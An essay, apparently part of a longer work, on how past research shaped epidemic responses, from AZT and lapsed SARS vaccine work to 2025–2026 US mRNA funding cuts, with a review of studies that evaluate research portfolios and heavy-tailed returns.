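Jerome Horwitz, a chemist at the Michigan Cancer Foundation, made AZT in 1964 with money from the NCI. He intended it as a defective building block for DNA. AZT closely resembles thymidine, one of the four normal building blocks, but it has a cluster of nitrogen atoms where the next block should attach. Once an enzyme adds AZT to a growing strand, the strand cannot get any longer. Horwitz hoped this would stop cancer cells from dividing. AZT did not work in mice with leukaemia, and he put it aside.

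Other scientists tested AZT on viruses before AIDS appeared. *Drug Repurposing Approaches to Combating Viral Infections* describes how Wolfram Ostertag and colleagues showed, about a decade after Horwitz made AZT, that it blocked a mouse leukaemia virus. At the time nobody knew of a human retrovirus to treat. The Belgian virologist Erik De Clercq tried it on three other kinds of virus, without success. He writes in *Selected Milestones in Antiviral Drug Development* that he had worked with mouse retroviruses but did not include one in the tests.

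After Gallo's 1984 papers, Samuel Broder at the NCI asked drug companies for compounds to test against HIV. The British company Burroughs Wellcome had found that AZT stopped mouse retroviruses and sent him a coded sample. Early in 1985, Broder's group found that AZT protected human T cells from HIV in culture. HIV's reverse transcriptase takes up AZT much more readily than the cell's main copying enzymes do, so a dose that blocks the virus can leave most cells able to divide. There was no animal model of AIDS when the first patient received the drug on 3 July 1985, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Plongée aux sources de la révolution antirétrovirale*.

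Besides AZT, Broder revived another failed cancer drug, suramin. In the 1970s De Clercq had found that suramin, an old treatment for sleeping sickness, blocked reverse transcriptase. He hoped it would treat leukaemia but lost interest when it did nothing for mice, as he recalls in *Sixty Years at the Rega Institute*. Broder telephoned him in 1984, and suramin became the first drug doctors tried against HIV. It was toxic and did not help patients. Few people remember it, although before the trials it had about as strong a claim as AZT to be the earlier discovery that would provide a treatment.

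Without Horwitz, researchers would probably have found a drug similar to AZT within a year or two. By 1977, a standard method of reading DNA relied on defective building blocks that halt copying, so researchers knew the principle. But Horwitz's project had also produced zalcitabine and stavudine, two of the next few HIV drugs, and finding replacements for all three would have taken longer.

### What AZT achieved

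Burroughs Wellcome's main trial began in February 1986. It enrolled 282 people who had recently survived their first bout of the pneumonia typical of AIDS or had advanced symptoms short of AIDS. Doctors at 12 American centres assigned them at random to AZT or a placebo every four hours, and neither patients nor doctors were supposed to know which. The plan was to treat each person for 24 weeks, but an independent board stopped the trial that September because so many more people were dying on the placebo.

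| | AZT | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 145 | 137 |
| Deaths | 1 | 19 |
| Patients with new opportunistic infections | 24 | 45 |
| Patients with severe anaemia | 24% | 4% |

The Food and Drug Administration approved AZT in March 1987, about two years after the drug's first laboratory test against HIV. In the trial that led to approval, the difference in deaths between the AZT and placebo groups was far too large to be due to chance. But only 27 patients had completed the full 24 weeks, so the trial could not show how long the benefit would last.

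Later trials showed that AZT's benefit did not last long. One US trial, ACTG 019, found that AZT delayed AIDS in infected people who still felt well. The larger Concorde trial, in Britain, Ireland and France, followed 1,749 such people for about three years. Half received AZT immediately, and the rest only if they fell ill. Estimated three-year survival was 92 percent with immediate treatment and 94 percent with deferred treatment, so starting early did not improve survival. HIV makes many errors as it copies itself, and some of the resulting mutants resist AZT. *Antiretroviral Drug Discovery and Development*, a history by NIAID, the NIH's infectious disease institute, notes that resistance appeared within days in some people taking AZT alone.

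AZT used alone did have one lasting success. In a trial reported in 1994, it cut the share of infected mothers who passed HIV to their babies from about 25 percent to 8 percent. A short course was enough because the drug only had to work around the time of birth.

Everyone else needed a combination of drugs, since a virus is unlikely to become resistant to several at once. In 1995 the ACTG 175 trial found that two drugs worked better than AZT alone, although another trial found no significant benefit for patients with advanced disease, most of whom had already taken AZT. In 1996 researchers achieved durable control by adding protease inhibitors, which block a different viral enzyme, to two drugs of AZT's type. US deaths from AIDS fell by 47 percent between 1996 and 1997, according to POZ's *Top 10 HIV Treatment and Prevention Advances of the Decade*.

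### Research begun after the emergency

The cancer research therefore gave doctors an early blood test, a weak first drug and proof that HIV was treatable. As an option on AIDS, it had a premium close to zero, because the NCI would have spent the money on cancer anyway. The case supports research on neighbouring problems more than research on any topic whatever, since animal retroviruses and HTLV-1 were useful because they resembled HIV, much as Carnehl and Schneider's model would predict.

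Most of what now keeps people with HIV alive came from research that began after 1981. NIH spending on AIDS rose from about 3 million dollars in fiscal year 1982 to 64 million in 1985, 260 million in 1987 and more than 700 million in 1990. The budget of its infectious disease institute grew from about 230 million in 1981 to 830 million in 1990, more than doubling after inflation. The money paid for a national network of drug trials and for much of the research on new drug targets. Tests that measure the amount of virus in the blood shortened drug trials from years to about six months.

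This growth shows that a government will spend heavily once it can see an emergency, but the large increases started only around 1986, five years after the first reports, and effective treatment took another decade. By the end of 1995, more than 300,000 Americans with AIDS had died. The delay was partly scientific, since nobody could design a protease inhibitor before identifying the virus. It was also partly political, and larger budgets in 1982 and 1983 might have shortened it.

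On the other hand, AIDS is a fairly good case for waiting until an emergency begins before starting research. HIV usually takes about ten years to make an infected person ill, and the epidemic has lasted for decades, so research that took fifteen years was still very valuable. An influenza pandemic would be over long before such a programme produced anything. *Forty years of investment in HIV research* (Read, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists more than 30 approved drugs in eight classes. Even this sustained effort has not produced a vaccine, because HIV varies so much and hides its genes in the cells it infects.

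## Research that was allowed to lapse

Governments kept paying for AIDS research because AIDS never went away, but most of the funding for SARS vaccines ended soon after SARS disappeared in 2004. Somebody has to keep earlier research usable until the next emergency, which may be decades away.

### Money that follows outbreaks

Kiszewski, Cleary and colleagues (2021), in *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined how steadily the NIH had supported vaccine research. They started with the World Health Organization's list of 165 COVID-19 vaccines in development in July 2020 and identified ten technologies that these vaccines used, from inactivated viruses to mRNA. In PubMed, an index of medical research, they found 51,530 papers on these technologies, of which 8,420 acknowledged NIH funding. They then matched those papers to their grants and added up what the grants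 had cost in the relevant years, which came to $17.2 billion for 2000 to 2019, at 2018 prices.

They then did the same for vaccines against particular viruses.

| Virus | NIH funding, 2000–2019 (millions of dollars) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 9,184 | More than quadrupled by 2014, then fell by half |
| Coronaviruses | 767 | Peaks in 2005 and 2015, after SARS and MERS |
| Ebola | 639 | Peaks in 2009, 2013–15 and 2019, around outbreaks |
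| Zika | 555 | One peak, during the 2015–17 outbreak |
| Dengue | 331 | A rise in 2016, then a rapid fall |

The other four viruses together received about a quarter as much funding as HIV. The World Health Organization named coronaviruses as a pandemic risk in 2016, just as NIH funding for coronavirus vaccines was dropping. China had a similar gap. Its main science foundation approved no Ebola projects before the 2014 outbreak, according to *Challenges and opportunities for China entering global research and development*.

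The dollar figures are rough. If a large research centre produced one relevant paper in a year, the method counts the centre's whole budget for that year. For mRNA vaccines, it gives about eight times the NIH total that Lalani and colleagues traced. It also misses other funders, and recent grants that had not yet led to papers. But the pattern is more reliable than the totals, and the fall in coronavirus funding after 2015 began too early for slow publication to explain it.

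Some of that fall was reasonable. As Kiszewski and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can test whether a vaccine prevents a disease that has stopped spreading, or know which strain will come next. Steady funding also doesn't guarantee a vaccine. HIV still has no vaccine, while regulators approved vaccines for Ebola and dengue after the NIH had paid for little of the published research on them.

The general technologies did better than research on named threats, and vaccine developers relied on them in 2020. This is a reason to fund methods that work against many viruses, but it is weak evidence for undirected research, because projects that scientists proposed themselves received only 9 percent of the 17.2 billion dollars. Most of the rest went to the NIH's own laboratories, to research centres, and to cooperative agreements, which fund programmes that the government initiates.

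Kiszewski and colleagues also estimated how mature the newer technologies were. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth in the number of papers on each technology, using a logarithmic scale, and called a technology established once that growth was slowing most sharply. By this measure, DNA vaccines and viral vectors were established before 2010, but mRNA and nanoparticles had not clearly reached that point by 2019. A funder who had used maturity to decide what to keep funding might have dropped the two technologies used in the most effective COVID-19 vaccines.

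### A SARS vaccine in a Houston freezer

Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi lead a vaccine centre at Baylor College of Medicine and Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. From 2011 to 2016 the centre led a consortium that developed a SARS vaccine, as the global health organization PATH recounts in *Could a vaccine candidate for SARS also prevent COVID-19?* The vaccine was a purified protein, similar in technology to hepatitis B vaccines already used worldwide. After it did well in preclinical tests, the team needed money for a first trial in people.

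By then SARS had been gone for twelve years. "We tried like heck to see if we could get investors or grants," Hotez told NBC News in an interview that the Houston television station KHOU summarized. Nobody paid for the trial. The French company Sanofi had also shelved a SARS vaccine, according to Fortune (2020).

Texas Monthly (2020) reported that at least 20,000 doses of the Houston vaccine were in a freezer in a strip mall when COVID-19 appeared. The team had tested samples every six months and found them stable, according to Hot Air's *A vaccine stored in Houston may work on coronavirus, awaits testing* (2020). Several news reports presented this as a missed chance to have a vaccine ready.

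The doses themselves would have made little difference, because they would have covered only 10,000 people at two doses each. Nobody knew whether they would protect against the new virus. The vaccine consisted of the SARS spike's receptor-binding domain, and about a quarter of that domain's amino acids differ in the COVID-19 virus. Early in 2020 McLellan's group tested three antibodies that attach to the SARS version, and none detectably attached to the new one. Some cross-protection was still possible. Other researchers found an antibody in the stored blood cells of a SARS survivor that neutralized both viruses, and it became the COVID-19 drug sotrovimab.

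A trial in 2016 could have established a safe dose, but it could not have shown that the vaccine prevented SARS, because the disease was no longer circulating. Its main benefit in 2020 would have been to save time. According to Baylor College of Medicine, Bottazzi expected a first trial of the SARS vaccine to start that autumn and take about a year. On that schedule, the results would have come after the mRNA vaccines had reached the public.

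The team also began work on a COVID-19 vaccine. Bottazzi estimated that by reusing the SARS procedures they could develop it in 12 to 18 months instead of about four years. India authorized the resulting vaccine, Corbevax, in December 2021, and tens of millions of people there received it, many of them children. Much of the value of the SARS research survived the lapse in funding because the people who had done it were still in Houston and knew how to make the protein.

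If the Houston team had completed a human trial of its SARS vaccine before 2020, Corbevax might have arrived some months sooner. Eight months would have put it ahead of the peak of India's Delta wave in May 2021, when vaccine was scarce, but a gain that large is probably optimistic. The new vaccine would still have needed its own trials and factories, and funders in 2020 preferred faster methods. Oxford's earlier MERS trial may have helped it start quickly in 2020, but so did a method that let it swap one virus's gene for another's. The failure to fund the Houston trial probably delayed one useful vaccine by a modest amount. Even so, the trial would have been worth funding, since a small first trial costs a few million dollars.

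### The withdrawal from mRNA vaccines

In 2025 the US government began to withdraw its support for mRNA vaccines. In May the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled a contract with Moderna for vaccines against H5 bird flu and other possible pandemics. The Biden administration had awarded the company $176 million in 2024 and another $590 million in January 2025, according to BioPharma Dive. Moderna said the cancelled award had given the government the right to buy pre-pandemic flu vaccine, which is close to a financial option.

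On 5 August HHS announced that BARDA, its biodefence agency, would wind down its work on mRNA vaccines, affecting 22 projects worth nearly 500 million dollars. BARDA would start no new mRNA projects, but it let some contracts in their final stages continue to avoid wasting the money already spent.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He said BARDA would shift the money to safer, broader vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutated. HHS gave whole-virus vaccines as an example. Kennedy added in a video that a single mutation can make an mRNA vaccine ineffective.

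Jeff Coller, who studies RNA at Johns Hopkins University, called these claims "factually incorrect" in Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases*. Other scientists told the magazine that mutations can weaken any kind of vaccine, and that mRNA vaccines are among the easiest to update. Jerome Adams, surgeon general in President Trump's first term, said the decision would "cost lives" (BioPharm International, 2025).

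Kennedy was right that protection against COVID-19 infection fades within months and that new variants have weakened it. But protection against severe illness lasts longer, and the original trials had found very high efficacy. The evidence on flu also contradicted him. Five weeks before the announcement, Moderna had reported that adults aged 50 and over had 27 percent fewer cases of flu with its mRNA vaccine than with a standard one. The same mutations also affect whole-virus vaccines, which are slower to produce in an emergency.

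Weissman told Undark that private money had replaced very little of the lost funding for mRNA research (*Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology*, 2026). This weakens the better argument the government could have made, that companies can now pay for the research themselves. Coller added that investors want products with clear commercial timelines. A vaccine for a pandemic that may never happen has no such timeline, so it is the kind of mRNA research least likely to survive on private money.

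Other funders have rescued some projects. HDT Bio, a Seattle company, had just begun a human trial of a vaccine against Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, a tick-borne disease, when BARDA ordered it to stop. Within days the Department of Defense, which had been sharing the cost, told the company to restart. Scientific American's *The U.S. Military Is Picking Up mRNA Vaccine Research* also describes a project with no second funder. Philip Santangelo at Emory University was developing an inhaled mRNA treatment for flu. Defence funding for the early work had run out, and BARDA froze the contract meant to pay for the next stage.

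In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a public-private fund, agreed to put up to 54.3 million dollars into the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. In return, Moderna will reserve 20 percent of its production capacity for low- and middle-income countries if regulators license the vaccine and a flu pandemic follows (CEPI, 2025). The trial began in 2026, with a target of about 4,000 adults. CEPI's funding is about 7 percent of the value of the cancelled contract, though that contract also covered other vaccines.

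### What happened to mRNA research in 2026

In *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (March 2026), Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues counted the NIH's remaining commitments. They searched the agency's public database for active grants mentioning RNA and vaccines, checked each one, and found 178 relevant grants worth $1.65 billion.

| Subject | Grants | Millions of dollars |
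|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 75 | 968 |
| RNA technology in general | 46 | 512 |
| Cancer | 19 | 75 |
| Bacteria, fungi, parasites and other subjects | 38 | 95 |

COVID-19 and HIV accounted for 53 of the 75 grants on viruses. The general work on RNA technology, which would probably be the most useful against an unforeseen virus, received nearly a third of the money.

The 1.65 billion dollars is far more than the NIH spends on RNA vaccines in a year, because some of the grants began as early as 1997. The effect of the cuts is also hard to judge from the study, because a search for active grants leaves out those the NIH has already ended. Live Science, citing the tracking project Grant Witness, reports that these include grants for mRNA treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and for basic research on how mRNA works in cells. HHS had said in August 2025 that its announcement did not affect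 other uses of mRNA.

In a commentary on the study, the virologists Alyson Kelvin and Angela Rasmussen wrote that defunding vaccine research "forfeits any possible return" on what taxpayers have spent. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes them in *RNA vaccine funding cuts threaten decades of scientific progress*. Kelvin and Rasmussen overstate the loss, since companies and other countries can still use the published results. BioNTech plans to invest up to 1 billion pounds in Britain over ten years, with 129 million from the British government, and Weissman says China now far outspends the United States on mRNA. If the work continues abroad, the world keeps the option, but the United States may have to wait longer for a vaccine.

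The government has since sent mixed signals. In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration refused to review Moderna's seasonal flu vaccine, then agreed about a week later, after the company promised a further study. In August it approved the vaccine, the first mRNA vaccine for flu. Coller did not see the approval as a change in the administration's position, he said in Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine*. Shortly before the approval, Moderna's president said the company was holding back some planned mRNA research until the outlook was clearer, according to NPR's *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* (2026). The NIH, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by about 40 percent, made 7,400 fewer grants of all kinds in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to CIDRAP's *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026*.

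### What decays and what survives

Parts of a research programme expire at very different rates once its funding stops.

| Part of the programme | What happens without money |
|---|---|
| Papers and gene sequences | They last indefinitely at almost no cost |
| Samples in a public collection | They last as long as somebody funds the collection |
| Cell lines, blood and vaccine in a laboratory's own freezer | They last while somebody runs the freezer and knows what is in it |
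| Written procedures | They last, but often omit details that the authors took for granted |
| Trained people | They find other work, and their shared experience goes with them |

Cetus could still obtain Brock's bacterium because he had deposited it in a public collection, whereas Gallo's group lost its only supply of a growth factor when a freezer failed. The Houston vaccine remained usable because somebody kept testing it. Storing such materials is cheap, but it still requires a budget and someone responsible for it.

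Tacit skill, the practical knowledge that nobody has fully written down, is harder to store. American nuclear weapons makers discovered this when they needed more Fogbank, a secret material last produced in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that they had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experienced staff had left. Relearning it cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed a warhead's refurbishment by at least a year. A vaccine team that had to relearn its methods during a pandemic could lose the time that early research is meant to save.

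Some evidence suggests that mRNA research is losing people. Coller told Undark that graduate students were reconsidering their careers and that laboratories were losing the money needed to develop discoveries for clinical use. Haitao Hu, who trained under Weissman, returned to China in 2025 after two decades in the United States, citing family reasons as well as uncertain prospects. Applications for jobs abroad from scientists in the United States rose by 30 percent from 2024 to 2025, but that figure covers all fields, and nobody has counted how many mRNA researchers have left.

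Upkeep can also cost more than it is worth. In the earlier worked example, letting the research expire after five of the twenty years cut its chance of being useful from 5 percent to 1.25 percent. Keeping it usable for the other fifteen years would add

(0.05 − 0.0125) × (100 − 10) = 3.375

This comes to 0.225 for each extra year. If the original research cost 1 and took five years, the team cost 0.2 a year, so keeping everyone would barely pay. Keeping a quarter of the team would cost 0.05 a year and return more than four times that, as long as those who stayed could train others quickly enough in an emergency. So it often makes sense to cut funding after an outbreak, but seldom to end it.

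The US government has recently stopped and restarted research on antiviral drugs. In 2022 the NIH awarded about 577 million dollars to nine centres to develop drugs against viruses with pandemic potential. Sumit Chanda, a scientist at the Scripps Research Institute, had a 67-million-dollar grant under the programme. In *A Conversation with Sumit Chanda, Antiviral Drug Discovery Scientist* (Walsh, 2025), he said he received an email at 12:52 p.m. on 24 March 2025 ending the grant at 5 p.m. that day. The NIH's reason was that the pandemic was over.

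Seventeen months later, BARDA raised the value of a new competition for antiviral drugs to 150 million dollars. The agency wants drugs that each work against several viruses in a family, such as the one that includes dengue, Zika and West Nile. The first nine winners will receive 2.5 million dollars each for early drug discovery work, turning compounds that show some effect into ones worth developing, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026).

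## What whole portfolios of research show

Taq polymerase, modified nucleosides, the stabilized spike and AZT are famous because they turned out to be useful, so judging research funding by them alone would be survivorship bias. A fairer test would cover a funder's whole portfolio, meaning everything it paid for over some period, including the work that led nowhere.

Some studies start from a success and trace it back to the research behind it, while others start from a body of research and follow it forward to see how much of it became useful. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same facts. Suppose a funder pays for 1,000 undirected projects and 100 directed ones, and ten of each contribute to a later success. An investigator who traced the successes back would find that half of the useful projects were undirected. One who followed all the projects forward would find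 that 1 percent of the undirected projects were useful, compared with 10 percent of the directed ones.

In general, if *a* undirected projects each have a probability *p* of proving useful, and *b* directed projects each have a probability *q*, the share that backward tracing credits to undirected research is about

*ap* / (*ap* + *bq*)

To choose the next project, a funder needs to know the probabilities *p* and *q*, the costs, and the size of the benefits. The funder can't work out either probability from the share alone, because the share also depends on how many projects of each kind were funded. This limits what anyone can learn from a backward study, including Lalani and colleagues' study of the mRNA vaccines.

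### Tracing successes backward

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense started Project Hindsight to learn what its research spending had contributed to its weapons. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two torpedoes, a howitzer and a cargo aircraft. According to the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, each team looked for science and technology that the system's predecessor had lacked, then interviewed one contributor after another until it reached the person who had the idea. The teams documented 710 "events", each made up of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

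About 91 percent of the events were in technology and 9 percent in science. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that undirected research accounted for only 0.3 percent of the total, or two events.

The method made a low figure almost inevitable. The teams concentrated on work done after 1945, but undirected research could take 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine for basic research on an assigned problem. Development of the Hound Dog missile began in 1956, which left undirected research only 11 years to contribute. Comparing each weapon with its predecessor also excluded any science they shared. By the report's own account, counting every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law would have produced a total far larger than the number of recent events. The count also gave every event equal weight, so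 the transistor counted the same as an improved torpedo part.

The definition of undirected research was also narrow, covering small efforts, mostly by one or two university researchers, that were not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a mission. The report found that undirected research had contributed more by training the scientists and engineers who later did the directed work.

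Hindsight also cannot be used to work out what fraction of research succeeded because, by its report's own account, "only successes were studied". Universities, industry and the military's own laboratories each had a share of the events that roughly matched their share of the applied research money. The shares of events may therefore reflect how the government divided its budget more than which kind of research worked best. The project never achieved its aim of calculating a return on the investment.

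The National Science Foundation, which exists largely to fund basic research, published a very different answer in *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced five innovations back as far as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic ferrites used in computer memory, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules in frozen gas. About 70 percent of the key events were "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge. About 20 percent were mission-oriented research, and about 10 percent were development and application.

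The TRACES data allow a rough test of how much the time window matters. Some 70 percent of the nonmission events took place at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the mission-oriented events. Out of every 100 events, a 20-year limit would keep 21 of the 70 nonmission events and about 12 of the 20 mission-oriented ones. If all the development work also fell within the limit, the nonmission share would drop from 70 percent to just under half. The window therefore explains part of the disagreement with Hindsight, but most of it must come from the definitions and the choice of innovations. A new kind of device, such as the electron microscope, is likely to draw more on recent science than the next model of a missile.

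Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, applied backward tracing to medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked specialists to vote on the most important recent advances in treating diseases of the heart, blood vessels and lungs. The ten chosen included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. Comroe and Dripps then identified 529 key articles that made these advances possible. In 41 percent of the articles, the researchers expressed no interest in a medical problem.

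They also classified 62 percent of the articles as basic research, which they defined as any attempt to find the mechanism behind an observation. The two figures differ because much basic research is done with a disease in mind. By these definitions, Karikó and Weissman's 2005 paper would count as both basic and clinically oriented, since it mentions the design of therapeutic RNA. The 41 percent figure is the closer match to undirected research, although it is based on what scientists wrote in their articles, and a grant may have had a purpose that they left out.

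| Study | What it traced | How far back | Share credited to undirected research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 20 military systems | Mostly to 1945 | 0.3% |
| TRACES | 5 innovations | To the 1850s | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | No fixed limit | 41% |

Comroe and Dripps's result has not held up well. In *Basic research and health* (2003), Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat the study for newborn care but found the original method too poorly explained to reproduce reliably. They used citations instead and classified between 2 and 21 percent of the underlying research as basic.

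There is no correct time window for such studies. A short window excludes the late and unexpected uses on which the argument for undirected research depends. A long one credits every new device to centuries of physics, which is fair but gives little help in judging whether one more grant is worth its cost. The three studies establish that practical advances draw on undirected work, sometimes heavily, but they cannot establish how often undirected work leads to a practical advance.

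### Following promising findings forward

In *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (2003), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis searched about 25,000 articles published from 1979 to 1983 in six leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. They found 101 in which scientists had clearly claimed that their finding could lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease, then checked what had become of each claim by October 2002.

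| Outcome after about 20 years | Findings, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Used widely for the licensed purpose | 1 |

Findings that had not led to a published human study within ten years rarely did so later. The strongest predictor of progress was a connection with industry. When one of the original researchers worked for a company, clinical trials followed about eight times as fast. This may be because companies joined the most promising projects, but the result fits the history of mRNA, which made little progress towards use in patients until companies began developing it.

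Each of the 101 findings already had a plausible medical use and had passed review at a leading journal, so a typical undirected project would presumably do worse by the same test. But the test tracked only the uses that the scientists had promised, and defenders of undirected research care most about unforeseen uses. A similar study of cancer drugs from 1964 would have recorded AZT as a failure. Brock and Freeze's paper on *Thermus aquaticus* would not have been in the sample at all, since the only application it proposed was detecting warm water. The forward study is therefore good evidence that scientists' predictions about their own work seldom come true, but much weaker evidence about the total value of the research.

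### What a smaller NIH would have left out

Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat tried to examine a whole portfolio in *What if NIH funding had been 40% smaller?* (2025). The Trump administration had proposed a cut of about that size. The NIH ranks grant applications by the scores that outside scientists give them, so the economists could identify the lowest-ranked 40 percent of what it funded from 1980 to 2007. They called these grants "at risk", assuming that a smaller NIH would have refused them.

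The researchers then searched the patents on the 557 drugs with a new active ingredient that US regulators approved from 2000 to 2023, looking for two kinds of link to government funding. A link is direct if the patent acknowledges a government grant, and indirect if the patent cites a scientific article that an NIH grant supported. The counts come from MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* and the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

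| Link found in the drug's patents | Any NIH grant | At-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| Patent acknowledges the grant | 40 drugs (7.1%) | 14 drugs (2.5%) |
| Patent cites research from the grant | 331 drugs (59.4%) | 286 drugs (51.4%) |

The largest of these figures, which drew the headlines, does not mean that half of the drugs would be missing. Patents cite articles for many reasons, such as describing the background or supporting a technical claim. Azoulay and his colleagues acknowledge that a citation does not prove that the drug depended on the cited research. In *Taking Stock*, a review of research on NIH funding, Sampat adds that such links "require further validation". Azoulay's team did use citations in the body of the patent, which some economists consider better evidence of intellectual influence than those on the front page.

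Arithmetic alone would also produce a high count. Suppose that 40 percent of the NIH-funded articles that patents cite came from at-risk grants, and that a drug's patents cite four such articles at random. The chance that at least one of them came from an at-risk grant is

1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87

This is almost exactly the share of NIH-linked drugs that had an at-risk link (286 out of 331). A drug whose patents cite dozens of articles is nearly certain to have such a link, even if no single article mattered much.

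The four economists therefore applied a stricter test, counting only the drugs for which at least a quarter of the patents' citations were to at-risk research. There were 65, or 11.7 percent. The threshold is arbitrary, since a drug can depend entirely on one of a hundred cited articles. But 12 percent is probably a better estimate than 51 percent of how many drugs drew heavily on the lower-ranked grants.

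Direct patent links give a lower figure but miss much of the influence of publicly funded research. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs approved 2010–2019* reports that the 7.1 percent of drugs with a patent acknowledging NIH support is close to the 9 to 11 percent with publicly funded patents in similar studies. Yet in surveys, laboratory managers have reported that publicly funded science informs more than 40 percent of industrial research projects. Direct links can also overstate the public contribution. *The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding to the Approval of New Biopharmaceuticals* warns that some of the NIH-supported patents it matched to products may have had little or nothing to do with those products.

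The study also leaves out grants awarded after 2007, research that influenced a drug only through later research, and the scientists who would have left the field, or never entered it, if the NIH had been smaller. These omissions make it an underestimate. Gleevec, a leukaemia drug approved in 2001, is one of the 286 drugs linked to at-risk research. Brian Druker, who led its development, said in Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may thwart new medicines* that the drug depended on earlier advances in gene mapping, gene cloning and the study of cancer genes. Patents seldom cite research that far back. In the same article, Azoulay says people should take the analysis "seriously, even if they don't take it literally".

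The drug data exclude vaccines, other biological medicines, diagnostic tests and medical devices, which is the most important omission for this subject. The mRNA vaccines and PCR tests could not have appeared in the study however much they owed to the NIH, and regulators approved AZT too early for it to be included. The study therefore provides evidence about ordinary medicine, and one can only guess from it about emergencies. It also does not separate undirected grants from the rest, and a low-ranked grant may have had a very practical aim.

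The study does support funding a broad range of projects. At-risk grants accounted for 14 of the 40 drugs with direct links, or 35 percent, which is about what one would expect if they were nearly as productive as higher-ranked grants. Clancy reports in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that the team found no evidence that the at-risk links were of lower quality. Fourteen drugs are too few to be conclusive, and Sampat describes an earlier study in which better review scores did predict more publications, citations and patents. Reviewers can apparently recognize good research to some degree, but not well enough for a funder to drop the bottom 40 percent without losing much.

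Estimating what a cut would do requires comparing research that received money with similar research that did not. In a 2019 study, Azoulay and other economists used the NIH's two-stage review, which had given some areas of research more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to a net gain of 2.3 patents by private companies. According to Sampat, about half of the gain came in diseases outside the main area of the institute that funded the research. Research often proves useful in areas its funder did not intend, and this is better evidence of that than any famous case, although the funder usually still had a disease in mind.

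The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, has estimated the effect of a smaller cut, according to the Denver Gazette's *Congressional forecaster says Trump health research cuts would lead to fewer new drugs* (2025). If the NIH spent 10 percent less on outside preclinical research, the earliest stage of drug development, the number of new drugs would eventually fall by about 4.5 percent, or two a year. The loss would be one drug in the first decade, nine in the second and 20 in the third. Multiplying by four, which the office did not do, suggests that a 40 percent cut would lead to about 18 percent fewer new drugs. That is much closer to the stricter count of 12 percent than to the headline figure of 51 percent.

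### Why a few successes dominate the total

Even a complete record of a portfolio can be hard to interpret if its returns are heavy-tailed. Human height is not heavy-tailed, because the tallest person in a city adds almost nothing to the combined height of its inhabitants. Wealth is, because the richest person may own a noticeable fraction of the total. Sornette and Zajdenweber (1998), in *Economic returns of research*, proposed that the returns on research resemble wealth and follow a Pareto distribution. If *w*₀ is the smallest possible return, the probability that a return *W* exceeds some larger amount *w* is

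P(*W* > *w*) = (*w*₀ / *w*)^*μ*

A smaller *μ* means a heavier tail. When *μ* is above 1, the average return is *w*₀ × *μ* / (*μ* − 1). When *μ* is 2 or less, the variance, the usual measure of how widely results spread, is infinite, so an estimate of it keeps growing as more results come in.

Sornette and Zajdenweber had no good data on research, so they used films, which also combine talent, investment and luck. Among the 100 highest-earning films of 1993, *Jurassic Park* earned 868 million dollars, *The Fugitive* was second with 349 million, and the last earned about 23 million. These figures fit a Pareto distribution with an exponent *μ* of about 1.3, and the exponent was around 1.5 in other years.

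With *μ* at 1.3, the average return is 4.3 times the minimum, but half of all projects return less than 1.7 times the minimum. About 85 percent of projects return less than the average, and the best 1 percent produce roughly 35 percent of the total. An investigator who picked a few projects at random would therefore usually think the portfolio much worse than it is, while one who looked only at the best projects would think it much better.

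The film data are weak evidence for these exact numbers. A list of the year's 100 biggest hits leaves out the flops, so it describes only the top of the distribution. Research may also have a different *μ*, or follow a lognormal distribution, which can look similar but has a finite variance. In 1957, William Shockley found that the number of publications by scientists at Brookhaven followed a lognormal distribution. The general idea is still plausible, given that only one of the 101 promising findings came into wide use.

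Sornette and Zajdenweber also simulated a country that spends a fixed share of its income on research and receives returns from this distribution. In one version, research returns roughly 40 percent more than it costs in the long run, but the formula implies that the country loses money on it in 76 percent of years. If the years are independent, about one decade in 15 has no profitable year. A government that reviewed the programme after such a decade would seem to have good reason to cancel it, but that would be a mistake because the research is profitable in the long run.

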